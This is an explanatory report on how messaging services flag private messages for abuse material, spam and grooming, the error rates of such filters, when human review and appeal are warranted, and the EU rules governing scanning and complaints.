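# Human review and appeal for automated flags on private messages

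## Automated flags on private messages and what follows when nobody checks them

Messaging services use software to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist images, fraud, spam and anything else the law or their own rules forbid. A flag marks a message as possibly illegal or against the rules. An action is what the service does in response to a flag, such as warning the user, blurring a picture, blocking the message, suspending the account or reporting the user to an authority. Some services have a person look at the message before they act. Others act on the flag automatically, and if no person hears complaints afterwards either, the system is an autonomous filter.

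### From message to flag

Suppose a service scans 50 million messages a day, and 500 of them, or 1 in 100,000, break its rules. A user sends a friend a photograph. The phone uploads the file to the service's servers, where a program calculates a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint, and checks it against a list of hashes from files already known to be illegal. A match produces a flag. If there is no match, the photograph may still pass through a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether content it has not seen before breaks a rule. The classifier typically returns a score, and a score above the service's chosen threshold also produces a flag. The service then applies a preset rule to the flag, which determines whether the friend receives the photograph, a blurred version of it, or nothing.

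The simplest fingerprints match only exact copies of a file. Under MD5, a hash function from 1991, the slightest change to a file gives it an entirely different code, so anyone who resizes an illegal picture or adds a small mark to it gets past the list. In 2009 Microsoft began work with Dartmouth College on PhotoDNA, which recognises a known photograph despite such changes. Hash matching has since spread beyond CSAM. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft expands protections against AI-generated intimate imagery*, the company is extending it on Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox to intimate pictures shared without the subject's consent. But hash matching finds only known material. A new abuse image has no fingerprint on any list, and neither does a grooming conversation, in which an adult wins a child's trust for sexual ends.

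Services use classifiers to detect new material. Microsoft's *Content detection* mentions models for text, models for images and techniques for detecting grooming. Services can also use a large language model, giving it the message and the written rule and prompting it to determine whether the message breaks the rule. The European Commission's glossary, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes these models as trained on large amounts of text to recognise, generate, translate or summarise it. A hash match usually repeats a person's earlier judgement about the same picture, whereas a classifier produces a new one, and their error rates differ.

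All this assumes that the service can read the message. End-to-end encryption prevents that, because only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt the message. WhatsApp uses it by default (Help Net Security, *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*). Instagram offered it as an option until Meta withdrew it on 8 May 2026. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* that Instagram would be able to read direct messages again from that day.

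A service can also keep the encryption and run the filter on the phone, where it checks a message before the sender's phone encrypts it or after the recipient's phone decrypts it. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) sets out the dispute over scanning before encryption. Supporters say the encryption stays intact because only scrambled text crosses the network. Critics answer that any inspection on the device breaks the promise that only sender and recipient see the content, and that someone could secretly add political opinions to the list of content the filter looks for. The company learns nothing if the filter only warns the phone's owner, but if the filter sends its flags to the company, the company learns much the same as it would from a filter on its own servers.

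### What a flag can lead to

The table ranks the actions by how hard they are to reverse when the message in fact broke no rule.

| Action | Effect on the user | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or blur | The user sees a notice or a blurred picture | Yes, usually the user alone, with a tap |
| Blocked message | The message does not arrive | In part: the service can let it through later, if somebody knows to ask |
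| Suspended account | The user loses every conversation on the service | In part: the service can restore the account but not the lost time |
| Report to an authority | An outside body receives the user's details | No: the service can send a correction but cannot recall what others have read |

Blocking a single message is milder than suspending an account, but a suspended user knows about it at once. On 3 August 2026 WhatsApp placed accounts in India and elsewhere "under review" and shut their owners out of all features for up to 24 hours. Many users complained on social media the same evening, and a spokesperson conceded, "Sometimes we get this wrong", in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *WhatsApp accounts under review* (2026). Techlusive's *WhatsApp glitch accidentally bans accounts, lock out users worldwide* (2026) reports at second hand that Meta blamed automatic moderation for mistaking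 legitimate accounts for spam or abuse; the underlying cause remains unexplained. Encryption did not prevent the reviews, since the notice on users' screens referred to "account activity and device info", which a service can examine without reading chats. Gulf News adds that some WhatsApp bans are final, with no option to request a review.

Reports to an authority are at the bottom of the table because the service no longer controls the case once it has made one. As a US company, Microsoft must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, and it also acts against the account. The reports include the username, the time and the IP address, according to Microsoft's description of its scanning in 2024. NCMEC's staff review each report and try to locate the incident so that the right police force can take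 it up. A person does therefore look at the case eventually, but by then an outside body already has the username.

### How private messages differ from public posts

If a service blocks a private message, only the sender knows the message existed, and the sender may see no sign that it didn't arrive. A mistaken block can therefore go unnoticed, whereas the mistaken removal of a public post would soon be exposed because readers can notice it and some may object.

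Context is also harder to get in private messages. An apparent threat between friends may be a line from a film they both know, and a nude picture may be shared between consenting adults. Tinder's *Case Reviews* describes some checks that require looking at only one image and others that require staff to understand the circumstances. In a private chat, those circumstances are in the surrounding messages, so a fair check may require reading more of the conversation than the program flagged.

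Having a reviewer read these messages intrudes on privacy, because people write things privately that they would never post. EU law also treats private messages as confidential by default. In a white paper on CSAM detection, the law firm Timelex describes the scanning regime that services have relied on since 2021 as an exception to general confidentiality rules. When a reviewer opens a false flag (a flag on a message that breaks no rule) in a private chat, they read something harmless that the sender meant for one other person, an intrusion that doesn't occur with public posts.

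### Apple's warning on the phone

Communication Safety, Apple's filter for children's devices, is on by default for users under 18. A model on the device examines photos and videos that the child receives or is about to send in Messages, AirDrop and several other places. If a picture appears to contain nudity, the device blurs it, shows a warning and offers ways to get help. Apple (2026) announced in June that the feature would also detect gore and violence starting with iOS 27, this year's iPhone software. Children aged 13 or over can dismiss the warnings and view the picture. Apple says that it is not notified of detections and cannot access the pictures. Adults can turn on Apple's Sensitive Content Warning, which blurs pictures in a similar way and also runs only on the device.

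In 2021, Apple originally planned to let parents of children under 13 receive notifications about sensitive images (TidBITS, 2024). It dropped the idea before launch over fears that abusive caregivers might react harmfully, according to iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27*. Apple's description from the time of iOS 18 rules out notifications "to the parent or anyone else".

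In the present version, information leaves the device only when a person takes a step that releases it. Where parents have set a Screen Time passcode, a child under 13 needs a parent to enter it before viewing a sensitive picture, so that parent finds out. Apple also offers parents an alert whenever someone enters the passcode on the child's device. A child who receives nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call can report the sender; the picture then goes to Apple for review, and Apple may pass the report to the police. Families who opt in also share usage statistics, which Apple's *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy* (2025) describes as aggregated and not linked to an account. After a false flag, a teenager can view the picture with a few taps, but a ten-year-old whose parents have set a passcode has to make an awkward request to a parent.

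### WeChat's silent blocking

Tencent's WeChat, the dominant chat app in China, blocks images without telling the people in the chat. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked out how the filter operates by sending pictures between its own accounts and watching which ones arrived.

Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (July 2019) describes how WeChat censors images, which the researchers worked out by sending test files. In one test, they altered only the hidden data in a forbidden picture's file, so that it looked the same but had a new hash. The altered file arrived the first time, but not when they sent it again seconds later. WeChat's server computes an MD5 hash of each image and withholds the image if the hash is on a list. An image with an unlisted hash goes through, but is also queued for slower analysis. Software then checks any text in the picture against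 forbidden words and compares the picture's appearance with forbidden pictures. If it finds a match, it adds the hash to the list, and the next attempt to send that file fails. Because the list can grow "without requiring human involvement", as Churchill and Delaney put it in the *South China Morning Post*, a hash match may only repeat the result of an earlier automated analysis.

To confirm that the hash was MD5, which has known weaknesses, the researchers built two files with the same MD5 hash: a forbidden picture of Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Citizen Lab's own logo. After they sent the first, WeChat blocked the logo, both initially and on a retry. Ordinary pictures would not share a hash like this, but the test still shows how an error persists when nobody checks, because sending the harmless file did not remove its hash from the list. A more natural case came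 up on 30 May 2019 with the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square. In one-to-one chat, copies with altered file data always arrived, which suggests that WeChat no longer forbade the picture, yet the unaltered file was still blocked. Some hashes did drop off the list over time, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

WeChat filtered images less in one-to-one chats, the most private setting, than in group chats. Of 111 images that it blocked on at least one feature, it blocked 36 in one-to-one chats and 109 in group chats. Senders received no notice and still saw the image in the conversation. The Hartford Business Journal reported that senders of blocked messages once got a note about "restricted words" or local laws.

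Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) followed with tests from November and December 2019. WeChat could now block some images the first time anyone sent them, 49 out of 60 in one test. In chats among accounts from outside China, the researchers saw no blocking but found that WeChat still analysed the files. They sent three sensitive documents among foreign accounts first, and WeChat then blocked all three in a chat with a Chinese account. At least 100 documents that had not first been sent among foreign accounts had got through on first sending. In its reply, Tencent stressed the privacy of its international users but, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat surveils international accounts to decide what to censor for Chinese users*, did not specifically rebut the method. Tencent may have changed the system since 2019, but because WeChat filters without notice, outsiders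 can only find out by testing again.

### Microsoft's automatic decisions

Microsoft's *Content review* states that the company may use automated technology to "identify and categorize violations without human review". Its examples are known hateful words in a Gamertag (a player's public name on Xbox), malware, viruses, spam and phishing, and images that match known terrorist content. For other flags, Microsoft's reviewers confirm the violation and decide what action to take. They look at messages, images and context, and can go back to the person who made a report with questions.

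Context seems to matter little in these examples. A virus does the same damage whoever sends it. The terrorist images are less clear-cut, since a journalist who forwards a known picture to an editor would also produce a match. The list is also incomplete. Microsoft describes a bot that joins live video calls involving users the company considers high-risk, such as those who have been in direct contact with people it suspended for sharing abuse imagery. If the bot detects such imagery, the call loses its video, and Microsoft mentions no human review before this happens. Tinder similarly says that automated systems act "in some cases" and staff review the rest, but it does not specify which cases.

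### Deciding, supervising and hearing appeals

A company that promises human oversight may mean any of these jobs, and the people doing them catch different mistakes. A reviewer who decides each case reads the flagged message and can prevent a wrong action or reverse a provisional one soon afterward. But this reviewer sees only flagged messages, so they cannot catch violations the program missed.

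A supervisor oversees the system but does not review individual cases. At Microsoft, trained analysts check the images behind hashes supplied by non-profits and other companies, and they keep checking the quality of the list. Removing a bad hash prevents any later false flags from it, but doesn't help a user who has already lost their account. An autonomous filter can also have supervisors. At Tencent, for example, somebody presumably maintains the list of forbidden words and pictures.

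People who review appeals depend on users to report mistakes. On Xbox, according to the Entertainment Software Association, an investigation team takes players' complaints and reviews their cases afresh. Human review of appeals is effectively absent where users never learn of the action, as on WeChat, or where another program answers the appeal. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users wrongly banned by Meta often get such automated answers.

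### The case for full automation

The most obvious argument for acting on automated flags without human review is speed. A phishing link does its harm when the recipient opens it, and abuse on a live video call may be over before a reviewer reads the alert. This is a good reason to act before anyone checks, but a weaker reason to skip review entirely, since a service can block first and have a person look within the hour.

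People cannot read every message, but whether they can check every flag depends on the category. Xbox moderated 14.8 billion pieces of content in 2025 and found about 368 million in violation, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*. That is about a million violations a day, and no company will have a person review each one. Microsoft's messaging services scanned over 9.6 billion images and videos for CSAM in 2024, but the scans led to just over 26,000 identified items, or about 70 a day, which a small team could review.

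Privacy is the strongest argument against human review. Each review shows a private message to a stranger, and when the flag is false, that intrusion may be the only harm anyone suffers. Automation also spares reviewers some of the worst material. Apple's warning gets the full benefit because no outsider sees the picture and a teenager who disagrees with the filter can continue anyway. When messages are scanned on a server, the benefit shrinks as the action taken on a flag becomes more severe. For example, most people whose holiday photograph had triggered a police report would prefer that one employee had looked at it first.

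## Deciding which flags a person must check

An employee can check a flagged holiday photograph only if the queue of flags is short enough. Most flags in the queue may be false, even if the filter is accurate, because almost every message it scans is harmless.

### How rare violations lower precision

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of messages that break a rule. The detection rate is the share of those messages that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.

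In an invented example, a service scans 50 million messages a day, 500 of which are violations. Its filter has a detection rate of 90%, so it flags 450 violations and misses 50. Its false positive rate is 0.01%, so it also flags one in 10,000 harmless messages, or about 5,000 a day. The filter's precision is therefore 450 ÷ 5,450, or 8.3%, which means about eleven in twelve flags are false. If the service acts on every flag without human review, it acts on about 1.8 million harmless messages a year.

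The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Even if the filter caught all 500 violations, precision would rise only to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, an eleventh of its present level. Prevalence matters just as much. On a service where 1 message in 1,000 broke the rules, the same filter would have a precision of 90%, so test results from one service can be badly misleading for another.

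Companies and officials often quote "accuracy" instead, which has several meanings. If it means the share of all messages that the filter judges correctly, the example filter is 99.99% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.999%, because it would be wrong only about the 500 violations. According to PPC Land (2026), Ylva Johansson claimed accuracy "significantly above 90%" for CSAM scanners when she was an EU commissioner. The article objects that such a rate would still produce millions of false positives across billions of messages. That follows if she meant the share of messages judged correctly. If she meant precision, fewer than one flag in ten would be wrong, and the number of false positives would depend on how many flags the scanners raised.

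The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) confuses precision with the false positive rate in one example. It cites Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, for a classifier that can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second figure doesn't follow from the first, because both can be true only if about a tenth of the scanned images are CSAM, as in a test set deliberately filled with examples. Microsoft's scans identified 0.00027% of items as CSAM. At that prevalence, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce roughly 370 false flags for every correct one.

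According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, which covers content in general, about one removal in ten was a mistake, and Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. Only the first figure indicates how many mistakes a reviewer would find among the removals.

### What the published error figures count

EU rules required messaging providers that scanned for CSAM to report their errors each year. The European Commission collected figures from five companies for 2023 and 2024. The companies calculated these figures differently, and none gave a separate figure for each technology it used. The table shows the three most informative results for 2024.

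| Company | What the software looked for | Share wrong | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Known CSAM, by hash matching | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm |
| Yubo | Grooming in text | About 13% | Suspicious cases in which reviewers took no action |
| Meta | CSAM, all methods together | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items or accounts that Meta restored after an appeal |

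Google's and Yubo's error rates are the easiest to compare because both are based on reviewers' decisions. Roughly one hash match in 185 was wrong at Google, compared with one grooming flag in eight at Yubo, a French social app. Meta's error rate is low partly because Meta counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations* (2025) reports an accuracy of 87%, but this figure is actually precision, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed as grooming. It does not measure how much grooming the software missed. Reviewers rejected the other 13% of flags, down from 20% the year before. Yubo may have improved its model, or it may simply have raised the score at which a conversation goes to a reviewer, which reduces false flags but misses more grooming. Some of the 13% may also be real grooming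 that a reviewer failed to recognise.

The Commission has no separate error rate from any provider for classifiers that look for new abuse images. Google uses such classifiers, but its ratio covers only hash matching. Yubo's image software detects nudity, and a specialist decides whether a nude picture is CSAM. A service that wants to know how often its own classifier is wrong about new images will need people to check a sample of the flags.

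The Commission concludes that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm material that software flags as possible CSAM. In *Chat control evaluation report*, the privacy campaigner Patrick Breyer finds significant error rates in the Commission's document. Google's hash-matching results support the Commission's conclusion, while Yubo's grooming figure supports Breyer's.

Hash matching should do even better than it did at Google. The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, an estimate based on testing. At that rate, the 9.6 billion images and videos that Microsoft scanned in 2024 would yield about one false match every five years. Chance matches can hardly explain Google's ten unconfirmed items, which the Commission doesn't explain. Perhaps the software correctly matched pictures that should never have been on the list, or reviewers disagreed with whoever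 listed them. Google's other matching tools may also be less exact than PhotoDNA. A person who looks at the picture can spot a mistake in the list that better matching software would miss.

An older case shows how poor hash matching results can be when violations are rare. From 14 July to the end of 2021, LinkedIn processed over 8 million files from the EU with hash matching, including PhotoDNA. Its staff manually reviewed 75 files and confirmed 31 as CSAM. PPC Land, drawing on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the 75 as accounts that LinkedIn reported to the authorities. According to LinkedIn, they were files, and it reported only the 31 that its staff had confirmed. The other 44 were about 5 in every million files processed, a far lower false positive rate than the example service has, but they made up 59% of what the reviewers saw. If LinkedIn had reported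 all 75 files without review, most of its reports would have been wrong.

In *Understanding the intentions of Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) sharers*, Buckley, Andrus and Williams (2021) studied why people had shared material that Facebook had already identified as CSAM. Critics often cite this study alongside LinkedIn's figures, although the two measured different things. Investigators first examined over 200 reported accounts for signs of intent, such as a hidden identity or search terms that sexualised children. Facebook then applied those signs to 150 accounts that it had reported to NCMEC in July and August 2020 and January 2021. It estimated that more than 75% showed no malicious intent and appeared to have shared the material for other reasons, such as outrage or a bad joke.

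The 75% is not an error rate, because the pictures were CSAM, the law still forbade sharing them, and Facebook reported them regardless of motive. Buckley and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a precise measure. But it does give reviewers a second job, which is to judge the context in which an image was shared. The study's examples include two 16-year-olds in a relationship who send each other sexual pictures, and an adult who coerces children into producing them. Both accounts could contain illegal images, but they call for very different responses, and a program that only recognises the image cannot tell which response is needed. Context from a reviewer can also help the police decide which case to take first.

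### A routing rule

A service can decide which flags a person must check based on how certain each flag is and how much damage a wrong action would do. In the table below, near-certain flags include matches with a fingerprint that people have verified and detections of known viruses. A probable flag has a high classifier score, and reviewers have found such scores reliable when checking similar flags. The remaining flags, which would be most of them at the example service, are weak.

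| If the action turns out to be wrong | Near-certain flag | Probable flag | Weak flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can undo it (warning, blur) | Act automatically | Act automatically | Do nothing |
| The service can undo most of it (held or blocked message) | Act automatically | Act provisionally and review | Do nothing, or review first if a child may be in danger |
| Much of the harm remains (suspended account) | Act provisionally and review | Review first | Do nothing, or review first if a child may be in danger |
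| Nobody can undo it (report to an authority) | Review first | Review first | Do nothing, or review first if a child may be in danger |

Each action has its own row, so the same flag can require human review for one action and not for another. If a photograph matches a verified fingerprint, the service can block it at once and suspend the sender provisionally, but a reviewer should look at the photograph before the service reports the sender. Any stricter legal minimum overrides the table.

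Two cases from 2021 show why reports need this care. Google's software flagged photographs that two American fathers had taken to show a doctor their small sons' genital infections. According to PPC Land, Google reported both men and the police quickly cleared them, but one never got his account back, even after he produced the police finding of "no crime committed". The European Commission says that in 2023 Google had people review all suspected new CSAM before reporting it. But a reviewer who sees only the picture may make the same mistake as the software.

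The last column reflects the severity of the suspected violation. A weak spam flag is not worth reviewing, and acting on it would annoy people for little gain. A weak sign that an adult is arranging to meet a child may justify a review even if nine in ten such flags are false. Because a review intrudes on private messages, the service should review weak flags only when the suspected danger is serious.

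The table also allows many decisions to be automated. For example, a service can block a known phishing link without human review, provided that users can complain if the link turns out to be legitimate.

### Selective deferral

The boundaries between the columns needn't be guesswork. In selective deferral, a model handles the flags that it can judge well and passes on those where a person adds most. A simple calculation shows which those are. Let p be the probability that a flagged message really breaks a rule. Let F be the harm of acting on a harmless message, M the harm of letting a violation through, and R the cost of a review, including the intrusion on privacy. The expected costs are then:

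- act without review: (1 − p) × F
- let the message through: p × M
- have a person look: R, if the reviewer is always right

Review is the best option when R is smaller than the expected loss from either alternative, which happens when p is between R/M and 1 − R/F. Suppose that R is 1 for a review, M is 50 for a missed violation and F is 100 for a wrongful suspension. The service should then have a person check every flag with a probability between 2% and 99%. The average flag at the example service, at 8.3%, is well inside that range. If the action is a blur and the loss to the recipient is no greater than R, the range is empty, so no flag is worth a reviewer's time. These weights are invented, and reviewers' mistakes narrow the range.

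Services already divide work between models in a similar way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a small, fast model examines everything and a large language model sees only grey-area cases, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. Checking every message with the large model would take too long and cost too much. A second check helps because one in twelve of the messages the second model receives breaks a rule, compared with one in 100,000 of all messages. If it cleared nine-tenths of the example service's 5,000 false flags and kept all 450 correct ones, 950 flags would remain for a person to check, and 47% of them would be correct.

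That estimate assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Experiments by Zhang (2025), which Kath and colleagues summarise, give reason to doubt this. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained to follow instructions, tended to miss abuse. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were further trained on human ratings of their answers, tended to label harmless text as abuse. Each tendency persisted across several datasets and differently worded prompts. These models are old, and newer ones may have different tendencies, but the experiments show that a model can keep making the same kind of mistake however often the service queries it.

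Human review also doesn't always help with low-confidence flags. In a study by Hartvigsen (2022) that the same survey covers, human raters agreed only moderately on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful, so a single reviewer's decision on such a statement may be as arbitrary as the model's.

Extra information can improve a decision even when a second opinion on the same information does not. Irfan (2025) tested models on short recorded conversations, in which a sentence like "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" could be neutral or hostile depending on the speaker's voice. Models given only the words reached 86% and 88% accuracy, and one that also analysed the sound reached 92%. The experiment didn't involve human reviewers, but it suggests that a service should send them the cases in which they can see something the model could not, such as the messages before and after.

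Deferral fails when the model is confident and wrong, because the flag never reaches a human reviewer. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found a likely source of such errors in hate-speech filters. They sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The filters often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged replies that argued against hatred and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, but missed hatred in coded language. If a filter has learned to treat a word as strong evidence of hate, it may give a friendly message containing that word such a high score that the message bypasses review, and the same people will be affected repeatedly.

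Hash matching produces no borderline flags, since a file either matches or it doesn't. WeChat mistakenly blocked Citizen Lab's logo on a flag with full confidence. Raising the threshold for automatic action cannot prevent such errors, so a service also has to send reviewers a random sample of its most confident flags and let users appeal decisions that no reviewer saw.

### Holding the message during the review

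A victim may suffer while a service waits for a person to check a flag before acting. Buckley and colleagues point out that every share of an abuse image victimises the child again. According to PPC Land, a coalition of 247 organisations warned in April 2026 that victims relive their trauma whenever somebody views or shares such material. The coalition was protesting against the end of the EU's legal basis for scanning, not against human review, but an image that reached its recipient while awaiting review would do the same harm.

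A service can avoid most of this by holding the message until a reviewer decides whether to release it. The account stays open, so the sender can continue every other conversation. If the flag was false, the sender has lost some time. For a phishing link or a suspected new abuse image, that delay usually does much less harm than delivering a criminal message or wrongly suspending an account.

The harm from holding a message for review depends on how long the wait is. At the example service, holding every flagged message would delay about 5,000 harmless ones a day. An hour may not matter much for a holiday photograph, but a picture of a sick child sent to a doctor may be urgent, and a delay of a weekend is hardly better than a block. The service therefore needs a deadline for review, and it has to decide in advance what happens to a message when a reviewer misses that deadline. It could reasonably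 release a message with a weak flag and keep holding one that matches a verified fingerprint.

Holding a message for review can't prevent every harm. If the filter takes longer than delivery, as WeChat's slower analysis did, the first copy arrives before the filter can flag it. A live video call has no message to hold, so the service has to act before a person checks the flag.

Grooming is the hardest case, because it builds up over many messages that may each look harmless. By the time the software flags the conversation, the child has read most of it, and an adult whose account is still open can write again or approach another child. Short of suspending the account, the service can, for example, stop the adult from contacting the child, or any minor, until a reviewer has read the exchange. A mistaken flag on the child's uncle would then cut off their contact on one app for a few hours.

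Holding a picture also does not help a child who is being abused now. That child needs the report to reach the police quickly, so a flag that suggests present danger should go to the front of the queue, and a reviewer should be on duty at night and at weekends.

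## What the law requires

A service in the EU may report a known abuse image to the police before any employee has looked at it, although the routing rule above would send the image to a reviewer first. EU law requires a person to confirm the suspicion before the service reports a new image or a suspected grooming conversation. American law doesn't require human review in either case, but the police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has opened. Some of the rules cover only abuse material and others only public posts, so a user who loses an account by mistake may have a right to appeal after some kinds of flags but not others.

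### The EU's interim regulation

The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law, sets the EU's confidentiality rules for private messages and has covered messaging apps and webmail since December 2020. The EU created a temporary exception for child abuse scanning in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend it for two more years on the same terms, while Parliament wanted a narrower exception that would end in August 2027. Talks reached an impasse on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the exception lapsed.

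Services had no exception to rely on for more than three and a half months. On 9 July Parliament voted on a new regulation that the Council had drafted. Members tabled 31 amendments, but Parliament adopted only a handful, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The adopted amendments all exclude end-to-end encrypted communications. The Council completed its approval on 23 July. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), leaves the regulation number blank, but the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) gives it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. The regulation applies until 3 April 2028.

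The exception allows services to look only for CSAM and grooming, so a filter for fraud or terrorist images needs another legal basis. It does not cover audio. The regulation lifts only the ePrivacy rules, so a service still needs a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Before using a detection technology, the service must assess the risks to privacy and consult the data protection authority, with a transition period for technology already in use.

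Article 1(3) excludes communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover messages that an on-device filter scans just before the phone encrypts them. WhatsApp's ordinary chats therefore fall outside the exception, and a service that offers both encrypted and unencrypted chats must not scan the encrypted ones.

Another condition is that software that scans text must look only for patterns that point to possible abuse and must be unable "to deduce the substance of the content". This is hard to meet for a service that wants to use a large language model to check whole conversations for grooming, since the model can hardly detect grooming without determining what the conversation is about. The limit does not apply to human reviewers, who have to understand an exchange to confirm a grooming flag, and the regulation expressly preserves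 a right to human review of such flags.

### When a person must confirm a flag

Article 3(1)(g) of the regulation contains two duties to involve people. The broader one requires "human oversight of and, where necessary, human intervention in" the processing of data. The regulation doesn't define either term or specify how many flags a person must review. A service could plausibly meet the oversight duty by having supervisors check samples and adjust thresholds, without anyone reviewing each case.

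Under the other, more precise duty, a service may not report previously unidentified material, or a suspected grooming conversation, to the police or to a child protection organisation "without prior human confirmation". This duty does not cover known material, and an explanatory paragraph at the start of the regulation describes hash matching as a process where a positive hit leads to a report. The justification is that an organisation has already verified the images on the list. Google's ten unconfirmed matches in 2024 show why a service might still have someone open the file.

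For known material, the more natural reading is that a match with a verified image is enough without human review, though there is some room for argument. Point (j) requires services to report every "reasoned and verified suspicion", which could mean that someone must verify the suspicion itself. But if a person had to look at every hash match, the separate rule for new material and grooming would be largely redundant.

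The clause also requires human confirmation only for reporting. It does not stop a service from blocking a suspected new image or suspending the sender's account before a reviewer has seen the flag. The law thus requires human review before a report, which cannot be undone, at least for uncertain flags. It leaves blocking and suspension to the general duty of oversight and the GDPR.

### Complaints, notice and stored evidence

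A service that relies on the exception must have a complaints procedure through which users can present their views "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation sets no number of days and does not require a person to decide the complaint. Services must correct the consequences of errors without delay. The text does not explicitly ban having software answer every complaint, but such a procedure would be hard to defend if the software kept repeating the original mistake.

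A company that removes a user's content, blocks their account or suspends their service must tell them how to seek redress from the company and that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. A report to the police does not by itself trigger this notice. If a company wrongly reports a father's medical photograph but leaves his account open, the clause on individual notice gives him no right to learn of the report, although the general information given to every user must mention that such reports are possible.

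A user whose content or identity a service has reported still has a right to a remedy. The explanatory text in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) expressly includes such users, and it describes complaints procedures as particularly relevant to people reported by mistake. But a user can hardly seek a remedy or complain if he first hears of the report when a police officer calls. Services have a reason not to notify users immediately, since a warning could lead a real abuser to destroy evidence. A delayed notice, sent once the police no longer object, would reduce the problem, but the regulation does not require one.

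Points (h) and (i) determine what evidence is left for an appeal. When a service has identified suspected abuse, it may store the content and related data to report the case, suspend the user, create a hash of reliably identified material, answer police requests or let the user seek redress. It must delete them when it no longer strictly needs them for those purposes, and after 12 months at the latest. The period starts when the service identifies the suspected abuse. If an innocent user finds out in the thirteenth month, the picture may no longer be available to either side at a hearing. If the review finds no suspected abuse, the explanatory text calls for immediate deletion, which makes it difficult to keep harmless private messages as training examples for new reviewers.

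Services must also report each year on the number and outcome of complaints and on the false positives of each technology. The first reports are due six months after the regulation enters into force, and later ones are due every 31 January. The Commission must provide a standard form, which could make the figures easier to compare than those for 2023 and 2024.

### The talks on a permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, and the three EU institutions began negotiating a common text on 9 December 2025, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. A round of talks at the end of September 2026 produced no deal on permanent scanning, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026), which is written from the opponents' side. There was still no agreement on 2 December, when the member states' ambassadors met to prepare for a final round on 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft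 warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) described the success of that final round as far from certain.

The main dispute is about whom a service may scan. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants searches to target individual users, require a judge's approval and look only for known material. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of everybody's unencrypted messages permanent. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised by the anoni.net community, lists at least nine countries that want this scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only.

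The outcome will largely determine how much work reviewers have. Under Parliament's position there would be few searches, all for already identified pictures. Scanning for new images and grooming would produce the uncertain flags that a person has to confirm under the interim rules. TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026) quotes an open letter in which more than 600 researchers warned that nobody can currently build a reliable system for these with error rates "below a few percent". If that means the false positive rate, a rate of 1% would give the hypothetical service about 500,000 false flags a day. If it means the share of flags that are wrong, a few percent would be better than Yubo's 13%. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles lists of abuse images, has dismissed objections of this kind as "misconceptions" about how detection works.

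The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law. But a document leaked on 1 December contains a proposal by Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, to drop the explicit exclusion from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on users' phones, Reuter reports. In July, the Council accepted the exclusion for the interim rules without committing itself to the same position on the permanent ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. If the talks fail, the interim rules continue to apply until April 2028.

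### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services, gives users far more detailed rights of appeal, but most of them do not apply to private chats.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content or suspends their account because the content was illegal or against its rules. The statement must include the facts, the legal or contractual ground and the possible remedies. It must also disclose whether software detected the content and whether the service used automated means to make the decision. The requirement does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

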